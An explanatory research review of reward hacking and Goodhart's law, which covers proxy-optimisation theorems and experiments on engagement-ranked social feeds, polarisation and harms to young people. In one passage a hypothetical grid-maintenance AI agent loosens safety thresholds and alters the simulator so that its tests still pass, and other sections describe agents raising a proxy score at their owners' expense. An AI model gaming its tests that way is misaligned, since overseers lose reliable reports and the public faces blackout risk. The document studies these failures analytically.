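The proxy improves at every stage, but true utility improves only while there is unused budget. After that, x increases at the expense of y, and each further cut to y adds less to x. Cutting y from 3 to 2 adds 0.42 to x, while cutting it from 1 to 0 adds only 0.08.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell measure this with what they call sensitivity, the extra utility that a feature yields per unit of budget:

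sensitivity of feature i = (∂U/∂s_i) / (∂C/∂s_i).

At (3, 3) the two sensitivities are equal. At (4.25, 0) the sensitivity of y (beauty) is 19 times that of x, so a small part of the budget would do 19 times as much good if it were moved from x back to beauty. The optimiser doesn't move it because doing so would not raise the proxy.

If the optimiser starts from (2, 2) instead, where utility is 4, it ends in the same place, where utility is 4.25, and people are slightly better off. But if it spends its spare budget first, utility rises to 6 at (4, 2) and then falls back to 4.25, losing most of the gain. Comparing only the first day with the last would show a success and miss this loss.

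### A condition for unlimited loss

How bad can it get? Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives a condition under which the loss has no limit. Take any level of utility, u, and consider all the states that fit the budget and have a utility of at least u, ignoring the floors. The condition is that this set,

{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u},

is compact for every u. A compact set of points is one that includes its own boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity. In this setting, anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction must eventually break the budget or push utility below u.

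If the condition holds, maximising any incomplete proxy will eventually bring true utility down to or below any given level, however low, provided that an omitted feature can fall low enough. This is not guaranteed without the condition, which tends to hold when each extra unit of a feature is worth less than the last or takes more resources to produce.

The two-feature example satisfies this condition. x can never exceed about 4.32, however low y goes, because 2^4.32 is about 20. If y could fall to −5, the optimiser would end with a utility of about −0.7. If y could fall to −10, the utility would be about −5.7.

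Neth also gives an example that does not satisfy the condition. Suppose the budget is x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y. Giving up a unit of x always allows one more unit of y, which adds twice as much utility. Maximising the proxy therefore also maximises true utility. If neither x nor y can fall below zero, the proxy and true utility are both highest at (0, 5).

### Neth's objections and replacements

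Neth argues that compactness is too weak in one respect and too strong in another.

Compactness alone doesn't guarantee that people end up worse off, because the theorem describes what would happen if the floors were low, and they might not be. The start at (2, 2) satisfies compactness, but people end up better off because y can't fall below zero. A slightly lower floor can remove this protection, though. In this example, lowering it from 0 to −0.3 would turn the gain into a loss.

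The compactness condition is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower bound. If u is below that bound, every state within the budget has a utility above u. The set of these states is unbounded, since the budget alone doesn't limit how far features can fall, so it isn't compact. But proxies can still do harm when there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth replaces the utility function x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which always lies between 0 and 1 and ranks every state exactly as before. Maximising x still leads to the same bad state, even though the condition no longer holds.

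Neth therefore proposes two other conditions. S is the set of states that satisfy both the budget and the floors, and s₀ is the starting state.

**Minimal Balance:** for every s in S that maximises u(s), some omitted feature k has s_k > b_k.

Minimal Balance means that the best achievable state has more than the minimum of at least one feature the proxy omits. When this condition holds, the state that maximises the proxy can't be the best one, because it has every omitted feature at its minimum. The condition holds in the two-feature example, since the best state has 3.32 of beauty, which is above the minimum.

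**Actual Balance:** some omitted feature k has s₀_k > b_k, and u(s₀) > u(s) for every s in S with s_k = b_k.

This condition holds when the world today has more than the minimum of some omitted feature, and every achievable world with the minimum of that feature is worse than today's. Maximising the proxy must then eventually leave people worse off than if nobody had optimised anything. The condition holds if the world starts at (3, 3), because no achievable state with y = 0 has a utility above 4.25, but it fails if the world starts at (2, 2), because (4.25, 0) has a higher utility than the starting value of 4.

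Neth's conditions also require less precise measurements of utility. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance depends on a ranking of states, which can be incomplete. Neither requires anyone to say that one state is 1.7 times as good as another, which would be hard to do when the features are happiness and beauty.

Actual Balance is the more useful of the two, because almost no real system achieves the best possible outcome, so falling short of it is a weak complaint. It is also harder to establish. Neth finds it plausible because the world is already somewhat well-rounded, but that is a general presumption that needs checking in each case. A district with no bus service, for example, has little to lose from a timetable designed only to maximise passenger numbers.

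### The size of the loss

Neth defines two measures of the loss, where s* is the state that maximises the proxy:

ideal proxy loss ℓ₁ = max u(s) − u(s*)

actual proxy loss ℓ₂ = u(s₀) − u(s*)

The ideal loss compares the outcome with the best achievable state, and the actual loss compares it with the start.

| Start | Utility at start | Ideal loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 6 | 2.40 | 1.75 |
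| (2, 2) | 4 | 2.40 | −0.25 |

A negative loss is a gain, so people who started at (2, 2) gained 0.25 but missed out on 2.40.

The ideal loss, 2.40 units of utility, is also the most worth giving up to find out and maximise what people really care about. If doing so would require more, the crude proxy is the better choice despite its faults. This is the best argument for proxies, and it is consistent with the theorems.

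### Limits of the model

These results describe where an optimiser ends up if it runs for long enough, but not how long that takes. Neth notes that working this out would need further assumptions about the optimiser's path. A company that replaces its objective every quarter may never get close to the final state.

The model also assumes that the optimiser uses all its available resources and keeps going until the proxy can rise no further, but many organisations don't. A manager who stops looking for savings once the depot meets its target leaves some of the budget unspent, so the omitted features may not be lost.

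Neth points out that a natural disaster or a hostile competitor might lower true utility even while the optimiser is helping. Outside forces might also stop an omitted feature from reaching its floor. So we can't confirm the theorem by observing that well-being fell after a company adopted a proxy, or refute it by observing that well-being rose.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem applies to externalities as well as failed proxies. They write as if the person harmed were the one who set the objective, like a designer who gets the wrong result. But Neth observes that the theorem requires only the proxy, not true utility, to rise with each feature the proxy includes. True utility, u, can therefore represent the interests of the drivers, who may not care about parcels at all, while the proxy is exactly what the firm wants.

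### Including everything with the wrong weights

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that putting every feature people care about into the objective may not solve the problem. They consider proxies that rise with every such feature but trade the features off at the wrong rates. Such a proxy always leads to a state where no feature can increase without another decreasing. But each of these states, including the one people like least, has some proxy that leads to it.

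In one hypothetical example, an AI agent runs a restaurant and is scored on both the number of meals it serves and customer satisfaction. For some weightings of the two, its best plan is to serve as many meals as possible and give up on satisfaction entirely, even though satisfaction still counts towards the score.

Neth's example shows how wrong the weights have to be to leave people worse off. Let the proxy be wx + y, where w should be 1. With w = 2, the optimiser ends at about (3.74, 2.74) and utility is 6.47, close to the best possible 6.64. With w = 4, it ends at (4, 2), where people are exactly as well off as they were at (3, 3). Beauty falls to zero only when w reaches 19. A rough guess at the weights does far less damage here than leaving a feature out, although a different budget would give different thresholds.

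Cross and colleagues also describe a program that controls two railway switches, which gives four possible settings. Its objective scores three of them the same way people do, but gives the highest score to the fourth, which causes a crash, so the program selects the worst setting. Cross and colleagues stress that they have proved only that such objectives exist, and they don't estimate how often training or careful design would produce one.

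### When a proxy can rank two options the wrong way round

Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, do without the budget and the floors. They ask whether a proxy could ever favour the worse of two policies, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Write J₁(π) for the true reward that policy π earns on average and J₂(π) for its proxy reward. The pair of rewards is "hackable" if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

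J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Moving from π′ to π then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that counts only the attic gives a higher score for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would value more. The proxy is therefore hackable, meaning that the robot can raise its score while making the owner worse off. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, because switching to a set of rooms with a higher score never leaves the owner worse off. Skalse and colleagues conclude that an omission is safe here so long as the omitted details, taken together, don't outweigh any single detail that the proxy includes.

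This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. One plan might be to clean only the attic, with probability 0.6, and another to clean the kitchen for certain and the attic with probability 0.5. The first plan scores higher on the proxy, 0.6 to 0.5, but the owner values the second more, at 1.5 to 0.6. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if an agent can choose its actions with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks all policies equally.

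*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* proves a more hopeful result for finite lists of policies. If at least two policies on the list behave differently, there is always a proxy that ranks the policies differently from the true reward, isn't constant and can't be hacked. An A/B test between two versions of a page is a finite list of this kind, so it could have a safe proxy, but the company may not be using it. In the earlier example of the three notifications, the list was short, but ranking by open rate still put the bedtime alert above the evening reminder.

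Hackability is a strict standard. According to the paper, an unhackable proxy guarantees safety, but a hackable one is "far from a guarantee of hacking", because the optimiser may never come across the policies that the proxy misranks. For example, a dishwashing robot's proxy would rank solving climate change below doing the dishes. This makes the proxy hackable, even though the robot would not solve climate change in practice.

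### Correlations that break under pressure

People usually choose a proxy because it has correlated with what they want in the past. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds its definition of hacking on this. It starts from a base policy, such as the way people drive now, and calls a reward a correlated proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward in the situations that the base policy produces. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. Like Actual Balance, this definition compares outcomes with the status quo.

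Pan and colleagues' simulated slip road fits the definition. When cars drive as people normally do, a higher average speed correlates with shorter journeys. This correlation breaks down when the optimised cars block the slip road, which human drivers rarely do.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the change in true reward:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × D)).

Both gains are measured in standard deviations under the base policy. D, the chi-squared divergence, compares how often the new policy and the base policy produce each combination of situation and action. D is zero if the frequencies match and grows quickly if the new policy often leads to situations that were rare under the base policy. If the new policy leads to situations that never arose under the base policy, the formula gives no guarantee.

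Suppose the correlation r is 0.8 and the proxy has improved by 0.9. If D = 1, the true reward must have improved by at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8, or about 0.38. If the same improvement required D = 4, the lower bound is (0.9 − 1.2)/0.8, which is negative, so the true reward might have fallen. The correlation is the same in both cases, but in the second the optimiser has moved further from familiar behaviour.

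They then trained agents in five simulations, with and without a penalty based on D. The table shows the median true reward from five runs (higher is better).

| Simulation | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
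| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

In all five simulations, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but maximising the proxy alone did worse than the base policy. Maximising the same proxy with the penalty did better than the base policy. The last column overstates how well the penalty would work in practice, because it uses the best penalty strength for each simulation, and a designer who can't observe the true reward would have to guess that strength. For the chatbot, the "true" reward was itself an estimate of what people prefer, made by another, larger model.

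The glucose simulation also shows how small changes can add up. A policy that gave slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step left the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalising only the differences between individual actions did not improve on the base policy in this simulation. A company that reviews changes to its product one at a time could similarly miss their combined effect.

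### When the effect is mild

Some proxies stop being informative and still do no harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, write the proxy as

M = G + ξ,

where G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy between the two. They represent optimisation as keeping only the options with M above some threshold m, and then raising m. They distinguish four outcomes. With no Goodhart effect, the proxy stays informative and the goal reaches its maximum. In the benign case, the correlation between M and G among the surviving options falls to zero, but the goal still reaches its maximum. In the weak case, the goal gets stuck below its maximum, and in the strong case, it falls to its minimum.

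The outcome depends heavily on the tails of the goal and discrepancy distributions, meaning how common extreme values are. Wealth has a heavy tail, while human height has a light one, since nobody is ten times as tall as average. An option can get an extreme score because it is extremely good or because its discrepancy is extremely large. If extreme discrepancies are much more common than extremely good options, a search for the highest score will mostly find options with large discrepancies. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes the same pattern in earlier results, where optimisation stays useful when the goal has the heavier tail, and becomes useless and then harmful as the discrepancy's tail gets heavier.

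When G and ξ both follow the bell curve, and G varies more than ξ, Majka and El-Mhamdi find the benign case. For a high threshold, the average goal among the surviving options is about

m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c),

where a is the variance of G, b is the variance of ξ and c is their covariance. If a = 4, b = 1 and c = 0, this is 0.8m. Four-fifths of any further rise in the threshold is real improvement, even though the proxy has almost stopped distinguishing the better survivors from the worse ones.

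Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a strong case, in which the discrepancy has a heavy tail and tends to be largest when the goal is lowest. The average goal value among options above the threshold then shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises. Clickbait might behave like this if the emptiest articles can carry the most exaggerated headlines. Surprisingly, a lighter tail made the decline faster in this example, because of how the discrepancy depended on the goal. So a designer needs to know how the discrepancy depends on the goal, as well as how large it gets. Designers can rarely observe either. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of how common heavy tails are in practice.

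### Does harm require competence?

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies agents that pursue a fixed objective defined by outcomes. Under the paper's conditions, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want, while simple or random behaviour is safe. The paper attributes the danger to "extraordinary competence rather than incompetence", which might seem to imply that simple algorithms do not cause harm.

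Their main theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. They relax this assumption only partly, by letting an agent generalise perfectly within groups of outcomes but not between them. People's values are more regular than that, so the theorem probably overstates how much designers would have to specify.

One example is an agent that maintains the software for a power grid. Its objective is based on the number of outages and whether the code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. This reduces outages but raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

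Unlike rewriting the simulator, loosening a threshold takes no skill. If an engineer set up an automatic test to vary the threshold and minimise outages, the test would loosen it too. The behaviour that Marklund and colleagues call safe comes from a policy with no information about its environment. An A/B test also starts with no information, but it gains some from each trial and more from the people who choose its options. Their result makes it less likely that a simple algorithm would cause a catastrophe by itself, but it doesn't rule out ordinary harm.

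They also prove a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information designers provide, there is some proxy that improves on the starting point when optimised by a limited amount, provided that some of the policies that look equally good at the start are in fact better than others. The two-feature example follows this pattern, with utility rising from 6 to 6.58 before it falls to 4.25. But the law guarantees only that a good stopping point exists, and doesn't give a way to find it.

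### Predicting what a real system will do

The theory predicts that the courier firm's scheduling program will shorten breaks to the limit set by law or by contract, or to the point where less rest no longer means more parcels. Whether drivers end up worse off than they are now depends on that limit. They may lose very little if the legal minimum is a generous 45 minutes. If there is no minimum, Actual Balance probably holds for them, since few drivers would prefer any schedule without breaks to their current one.

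In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom proved that workers with several tasks shift their effort from those that are hard to measure to those that are easy to measure. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies their result to AI systems. An employer usually can't see exactly how a worker's measured performance responds to each kind of effort, but the designers of an AI system can often inspect the formula that scores it. The paper uses this to derive an index that predicts, for each aspect of quality, which way the system's behaviour will shift and how severe the shift will be compared with shifts in the other aspects.

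The formula alone is not enough to predict how much people will lose, or how soon. The courier firm would also need to know how many extra parcels a shorter break yields and how much the lost rest matters to drivers. It could start to measure both with a trial that randomly assigns different minimum breaks to depots and records accidents and fatigue as well as parcels.

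## What do feeds ranked for engagement show people, and do people want it?

Feeds ranked for engagement show people more anger and more political hostility than feeds in date order. Users don't much want the extra political content, although they spend longer on the platform when their feed is ranked this way. Experimental results are fairly consistent on these points, but much less consistent on whether the posts change anyone's opinions.

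### How the ranking works

Companies tune their feeds to increase measures such as session length and return visits because these represent attention they can sell to advertisers, as the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University explains. Companies cannot sort posts by session length directly, so their rankers predict how each user will respond to each post.

X, formerly Twitter, released the code of its new ranker on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. The notes that accompany the code, xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm*, describe a process with four main steps:

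1. Gather candidates. The system collects posts from accounts the user follows and adds posts from elsewhere on X that another model has picked out.
2. Predict. A neural network estimates the probability that this user will like each post, reply to it, share it, block its author and so on.
3. Multiply each probability by a weight and add up the results.
4. Sort the posts by their totals.

The documentation site Mintlify gives the formula for the third step, which amounts to

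score = Σ wₐ × P(a)

Here P(a) is the predicted probability that the user takes action a, and wₐ is the weight the company gives that action. Blocking, muting and reporting have negative weights.

X's code scores a post for each user by multiplying the predicted chance of each action by a weight and adding the results. Past likes and reports aren't counted in this sum. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an article about the code, a like has a weight of 0.5 and a report has a weight of −234. People often misread these weights, and a rumour spread that one report cancels 468 likes. If a user has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.01% chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.025 to the score and the report subtracts 0.023. Much of the report's large weight makes up for how rarely people report anything.

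Take two invented posts, a friend's wedding photo and a stranger's complaint about cyclists.

| Action | Weight | Wedding photo | Cyclist complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 20% | 6% |
| Reply | 1 | 2% | 8% |
| Reshare | 2 | 1% | 3% |
| Hide | −10 | 0.1% | 0.4% |

The photo scores 0.20 + 0.02 + 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.23, and the complaint scores 0.06 + 0.08 + 0.06 − 0.04 = 0.16, so the photo comes first. If the company raises the weight of a reply from 1 to 5, the photo scores 0.31 and the complaint 0.48, so the complaint comes first, even though the predictions and the user haven't changed. This happens whenever a reply is worth more than about 2.2 likes.

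The network that makes the predictions may be enormous, but the rule that uses them is a weighted sum with a few adjustable numbers, which companies can set by A/B test.

### Facebook's change of weights in 2018

Facebook made a change of this kind in January 2018, when its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", such as conversations between friends, over passive reading and watching. He said he expected people to spend less time on the site. In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal described the point system behind the change, using internal documents copied by a former employee, Frances Haugen. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text five, and a substantial comment 30. Multipliers adjusted the points according to how the people involved were connected.

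A long comment was worth 30 points whether it was part of a friendly conversation or an argument. Jonah Peretti, the head of the media company BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that a BuzzFeed list about things white people say had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race. BuzzFeed's pieces on self-care and animals struggled to find readers. Political parties in Europe told Facebook that they had started to post more attacks because attacks now spread further. One Polish party's staff estimated that the negative share of their posts had risen from half to 80%. Facebook's own data scientists warned of "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news.

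Facebook responded that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that it had a team to track these down. A spokesperson added that partisan divisions in America had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Facebook also changed some of the weights. It removed a bonus for posts about politics and health that the system expected long chains of users to reshare. In September 2020, according to the Washington Post, it cut the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero. But according to the Journal's documents, Zuckerberg would not extend the first change more widely if it reduced interaction too much.

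The documents are strong evidence of what Facebook's staff believed and what the parties told them, but weaker evidence of the size of the effect, because a party may blame an algorithm to excuse its own negative campaigning. They also don't settle what kind of failure this was. If Facebook wanted friendlier conversations, its proxy failed. But some staff were also worried that users were commenting less, and if the aim was to reverse that, a comment thread full of insults met the aim while harming other people.

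### Engagement and enjoyment

A ranker that correctly predicts what someone will click on can still show them posts they would rather not have seen. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after noticing that a guest has emptied it. The guest was hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

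Their model divides the user into two decision-makers. "System 2" is thoughtful. While it is still interested, it gains v on average from each post and gives up W, the value of doing something else. After each post it remains interested with probability q. "System 1" acts on impulse. With probability p a post appeals to it, and the user goes straight on to the next post whether or not system 2 has had enough. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. For a user who opens the app, the expected number of posts viewed is

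T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

and the expected net benefit, as system 2 judges it, is

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

In each formula, the first term covers the posts viewed while system 2 was interested, and the second covers the posts viewed afterwards. If S would be negative, the user stays away and both quantities are zero.

Suppose v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, and the company makes its content more and more moreish.

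| Moreishness, p | Posts viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1/2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3/4 | 8 | 2 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| 9/10 | 0 (user quits) | 0 |

The user views twice as many posts while the benefit disappears, and then abruptly gives up the app. The company could instead leave p at zero and raise q to 0.875 by finding posts that stay interesting for longer. Users would again view eight posts, but their net benefit would be 8 instead of 2. An A/B test that counts posts viewed would give both changes the same score.

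Moreish content isn't always bad for people, since content that is hard to resist may also be good. Suppose that, in this example, v rises by 0.8 for each unit of p. As p increases, viewing rises throughout, but the net benefit climbs from 5 to a peak of 6 at p = 1/2 and then falls to zero at a p of about 0.9.

The company in this model wants its users to be happy, and fails only because it treats what they do as evidence of what they want. The model counts only system 2's preferences, but some people would object that an impulsive pleasure is still a pleasure. It also assumes that users know what a typical visit is worth to them, so nobody in it keeps using an app that is worse than no app. The model therefore shows harm only in comparison with a less moreish feed.

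### What ranking adds to a feed

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether real feeds work this way. They asked 806 Twitter users about their own feeds in February 2023. For each person, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in shuffled order. The table gives the differences in standard deviations (SD). By convention, 0.2 SD is small and 0.8 SD is large.

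| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with date order (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 |
| Anger the author expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see political tweets like this | −0.18 |

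Overall, users liked the tweets in the ranked feed very slightly more than the ones they would have seen in date order, but they liked its political tweets less. Twitter's internal A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed, even though it showed them political tweets they said they wanted less.

Survey answers are also an imperfect measure of what people want. People may say they want calmer politics and still enjoy political fights. Participants rated 20 tweets one at a time, which is unlike scrolling, and they were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users in general. The finding about anger is more reliable, because the language model GPT-4 labelled the same tweets and gave similar results. The comparison with date order may understate the effect of ranking, because a ranked feed influences whom people follow and what they post, and both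 also affect the feed in date order.

The researchers had no control over Twitter's formula, but William Brady and colleagues built their own rankers for the social network Bluesky, as described in Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026). For the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election, they randomly assigned 2,000 American users to a feed ranked for engagement, a feed in date order or a feed that demoted extreme and very frequent posters. Compared with date order, the engagement feed contained roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content before the election and nearly 80% more after it.

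On Bluesky, people whose feed was ranked for engagement came to see their network as more hostile to the other party. They also underestimated how inappropriate other users found toxic posts. Their own posting, liking and sharing did not change significantly. After the election, they said they enjoyed Bluesky less than people whose feed demoted extreme posters. The study is close to a trial that changes only the feed's objective, but Bluesky's users lean left, so the effects may be larger or smaller on other platforms.

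### Effects on political attitudes

Affective polarisation is dislike of the other party and its supporters. Researchers often measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate a party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, tested whether hostile posts cause this dislike. Their browser extension intercepted the X feeds of 1,256 people during the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model scored each political post on eight features, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts that showed at least four. Participants used X as usual for three days. For the next week, the extension moved flagged posts down the feed for some participants and added more flagged posts for others.

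The study's preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), reports that people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise, with confidence intervals that run from almost nothing to more than 4 degrees. In surveys inside the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts also reported about 5 points less anger on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more reported about 5 points more. The difference in anger had gone by the final survey. The experiment shows that hostile posts affect how people feel, but not how many of those posts were in the feed because of X's ranking.

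*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, which randomly assigned active American users to X's ranked feed or its chronological one for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Of these users, 4,965 completed the final survey. The ranked feed had 58% fewer posts from news organisations than the chronological feed and 27% more from political activists. Conservative posts were 20% more common in the ranked feed, and liberal posts 3%.

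People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more engaged, by 0.14 standard deviations, and moved to the right on current issues. For example, 25% of them called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed, and 41% had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33%. Turning the ranking off for people who already had it changed none of these views. Neither switch changed affective polarisation or wellbeing.

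Gauthier and colleagues establish that a feed ranking can change users' political views without their asking. Their experiment doesn't establish that the engagement objective caused the shift to the right. They warn that the effects depend on the preferences of X's owner, by then Elon Musk, although an earlier study had found that Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing posts in 2016. The shift also isn't a harm by any standard that nearly everyone accepts, and plenty of people would welcome it.

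The best-known evidence on the other side comes from the 2020 American election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, on *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* They studied more than 20,000 people on each platform and gave randomly chosen users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their affective polarisation, political knowledge and views on issues did not measurably change.

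### Why the results differ

Part of the reason the chronological feed in the Meta study did not reduce polarisation is that it changed many things at once. Facebook users saw fewer uncivil posts but more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, and these effects may have cancelled out. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the ranking of hostile posts. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* gives a similar explanation for why its own trial of alternative rankings reduced polarisation when the Meta studies had not.

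Turning a ranking off may also come too late to undo its effects. On X, people who switched to the ranked feed began to follow conservative activists. Gauthier and colleagues found that, in date order, these people's feeds would contain 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Most of Meta's users had used ranked feeds for years before the study, so a chronological feed would still have drawn on accounts that the ranking had led them to. This is plausible but unproved, because only 24% of the X users had started on the chronological feed, and people who deliberately choose it may respond differently from everyone else.

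The results also depend on which outcome a study measures. The X and Meta experiments both found that switching to or from date order had no effect on affective polarisation. Feelings about parties change more slowly than opinions about a news story from that summer. Milli and colleagues asked for a reaction straight after each tweet, which picks up feelings that might fade within the hour.

Length of exposure probably matters less than one might expect. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to rerank Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months, with 9,386 participants and five alternative rankings. On average, the gap between people's feelings for their own party and for the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees, no more than the shift Piccardi and colleagues found after a week.

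All of these experiments changed what some people saw while everyone else went on posting as before. If Facebook's change of weights did lead parties to write more attacks, those attacks would have reached both the treatment and control groups, so comparing the groups would not reveal the effect.

### Does hostility keep people on the platform?

If hostile posts hold people's attention, hiding them should reduce engagement with a platform. Stray and colleagues cite a 2022 field experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and others as causal evidence that toxic content attracts engagement. The results of other trials are less clear-cut.

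In the preprint by Piccardi and colleagues, people who saw fewer hostile posts reshared 0.46% of the posts they saw, compared with 0.74% in the control group, and liked 4.15%, compared with 4.96%. Neither difference was statistically significant. According to ScienceBlog, however, the published version reports that these participants spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts in total, but engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they saw. In the preprint, political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. A feed ranked for engagement might therefore promote hostile posts mainly because it promotes political ones.

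Filtering offensive content can also leave users' habits largely unchanged. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) describes two randomised trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods. The second trial used an automatic classifier to filter posts and comments in the feed. The filters hid offensive content, but users did not join in more, visit more often or write less of it themselves. Platforms that introduce such filters often say that they will encourage people to take part.

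People sometimes see less hostility because they see fewer posts overall. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports an experiment that replaced ranked posts with randomly chosen ones on a platform in India. Users shared fewer toxic posts, but more because they viewed fewer posts than because of any change in how likely they were to share a toxic one. A drop in toxic sharing on one platform achieves less if people look for the same material elsewhere.

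The five alternative rankings in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge reduced daily use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes and of Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but raised use of X by 0.32 minutes. So X's own ranking apparently did not maximise the time these users spent there. That suggests the company could show less hostility without losing use, at least on desktop computers, the only devices the extension covered. However, users reported slightly worse experiences with the new feeds on average, by 0.038 SD, mostly because of two rankings that inserted news or posts that contradicted political stereotypes.

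### Effects on users and on other people

Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) point out in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* that a recommender has to serve users, the people who make the content, the platform and people who don't use it. But an engagement ranker records only what users do.

Some of the harm falls on the users themselves, who feel angrier while they scroll, may stay longer than they meant to, and get a distorted idea of what other people consider acceptable. For adults these effects look small, and the trials on X and in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge found no significant effect on wellbeing.

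Feeds also harm people who may never have opened the app. Supporters of the other party find their neighbours colder towards them, news organisations lose readers to activists, and voters live with the results when feeds shift other people's opinions. A user who is happy with the feed has no reason to complain about these externalities.

Ranking feeds by what users say they want, instead of by clicks, would therefore solve only part of the problem. Milli and colleagues tried this by choosing, from the roughly 20 tweets each participant had rated, the ten that the participant most wanted to see. These feeds were less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. But they were less partisan almost entirely because they dropped tweets by the other side, and less hostile because they dropped attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feeds, and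 readers thought no better of the other side. A larger pool of tweets might have included more civil ones from political opponents, which participants might have been glad to see.

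## Have feeds ranked for engagement harmed young people?

Systems that recommend whatever people are likely to engage with have harmed some young people, most clearly by suggesting children's accounts to adults who wanted to abuse them. It is much less certain that engagement ranking has damaged teenagers' mental health in general. The trials of alternative feeds found no significant effect on wellbeing, but they studied adults. Most of the evidence on teenagers concerns social media as a whole and doesn't isolate the effects of ranking.

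Much of what the public knows about Meta's internal research comes from lawsuits. New Mexico sued the company in December 2023, and the case went through two trials in 2026. Chief Judge Bryan Biedscheid of the First Judicial District Court ruled on 6 August in *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026).

### Children recommended to adults who seek them

Instagram and Facebook suggest people to connect with as well as posts. The judge found that Meta's algorithms recommend children's accounts to sexual predators, and predators' accounts to children, when the algorithms predict that the suggestion will lead to engagement.

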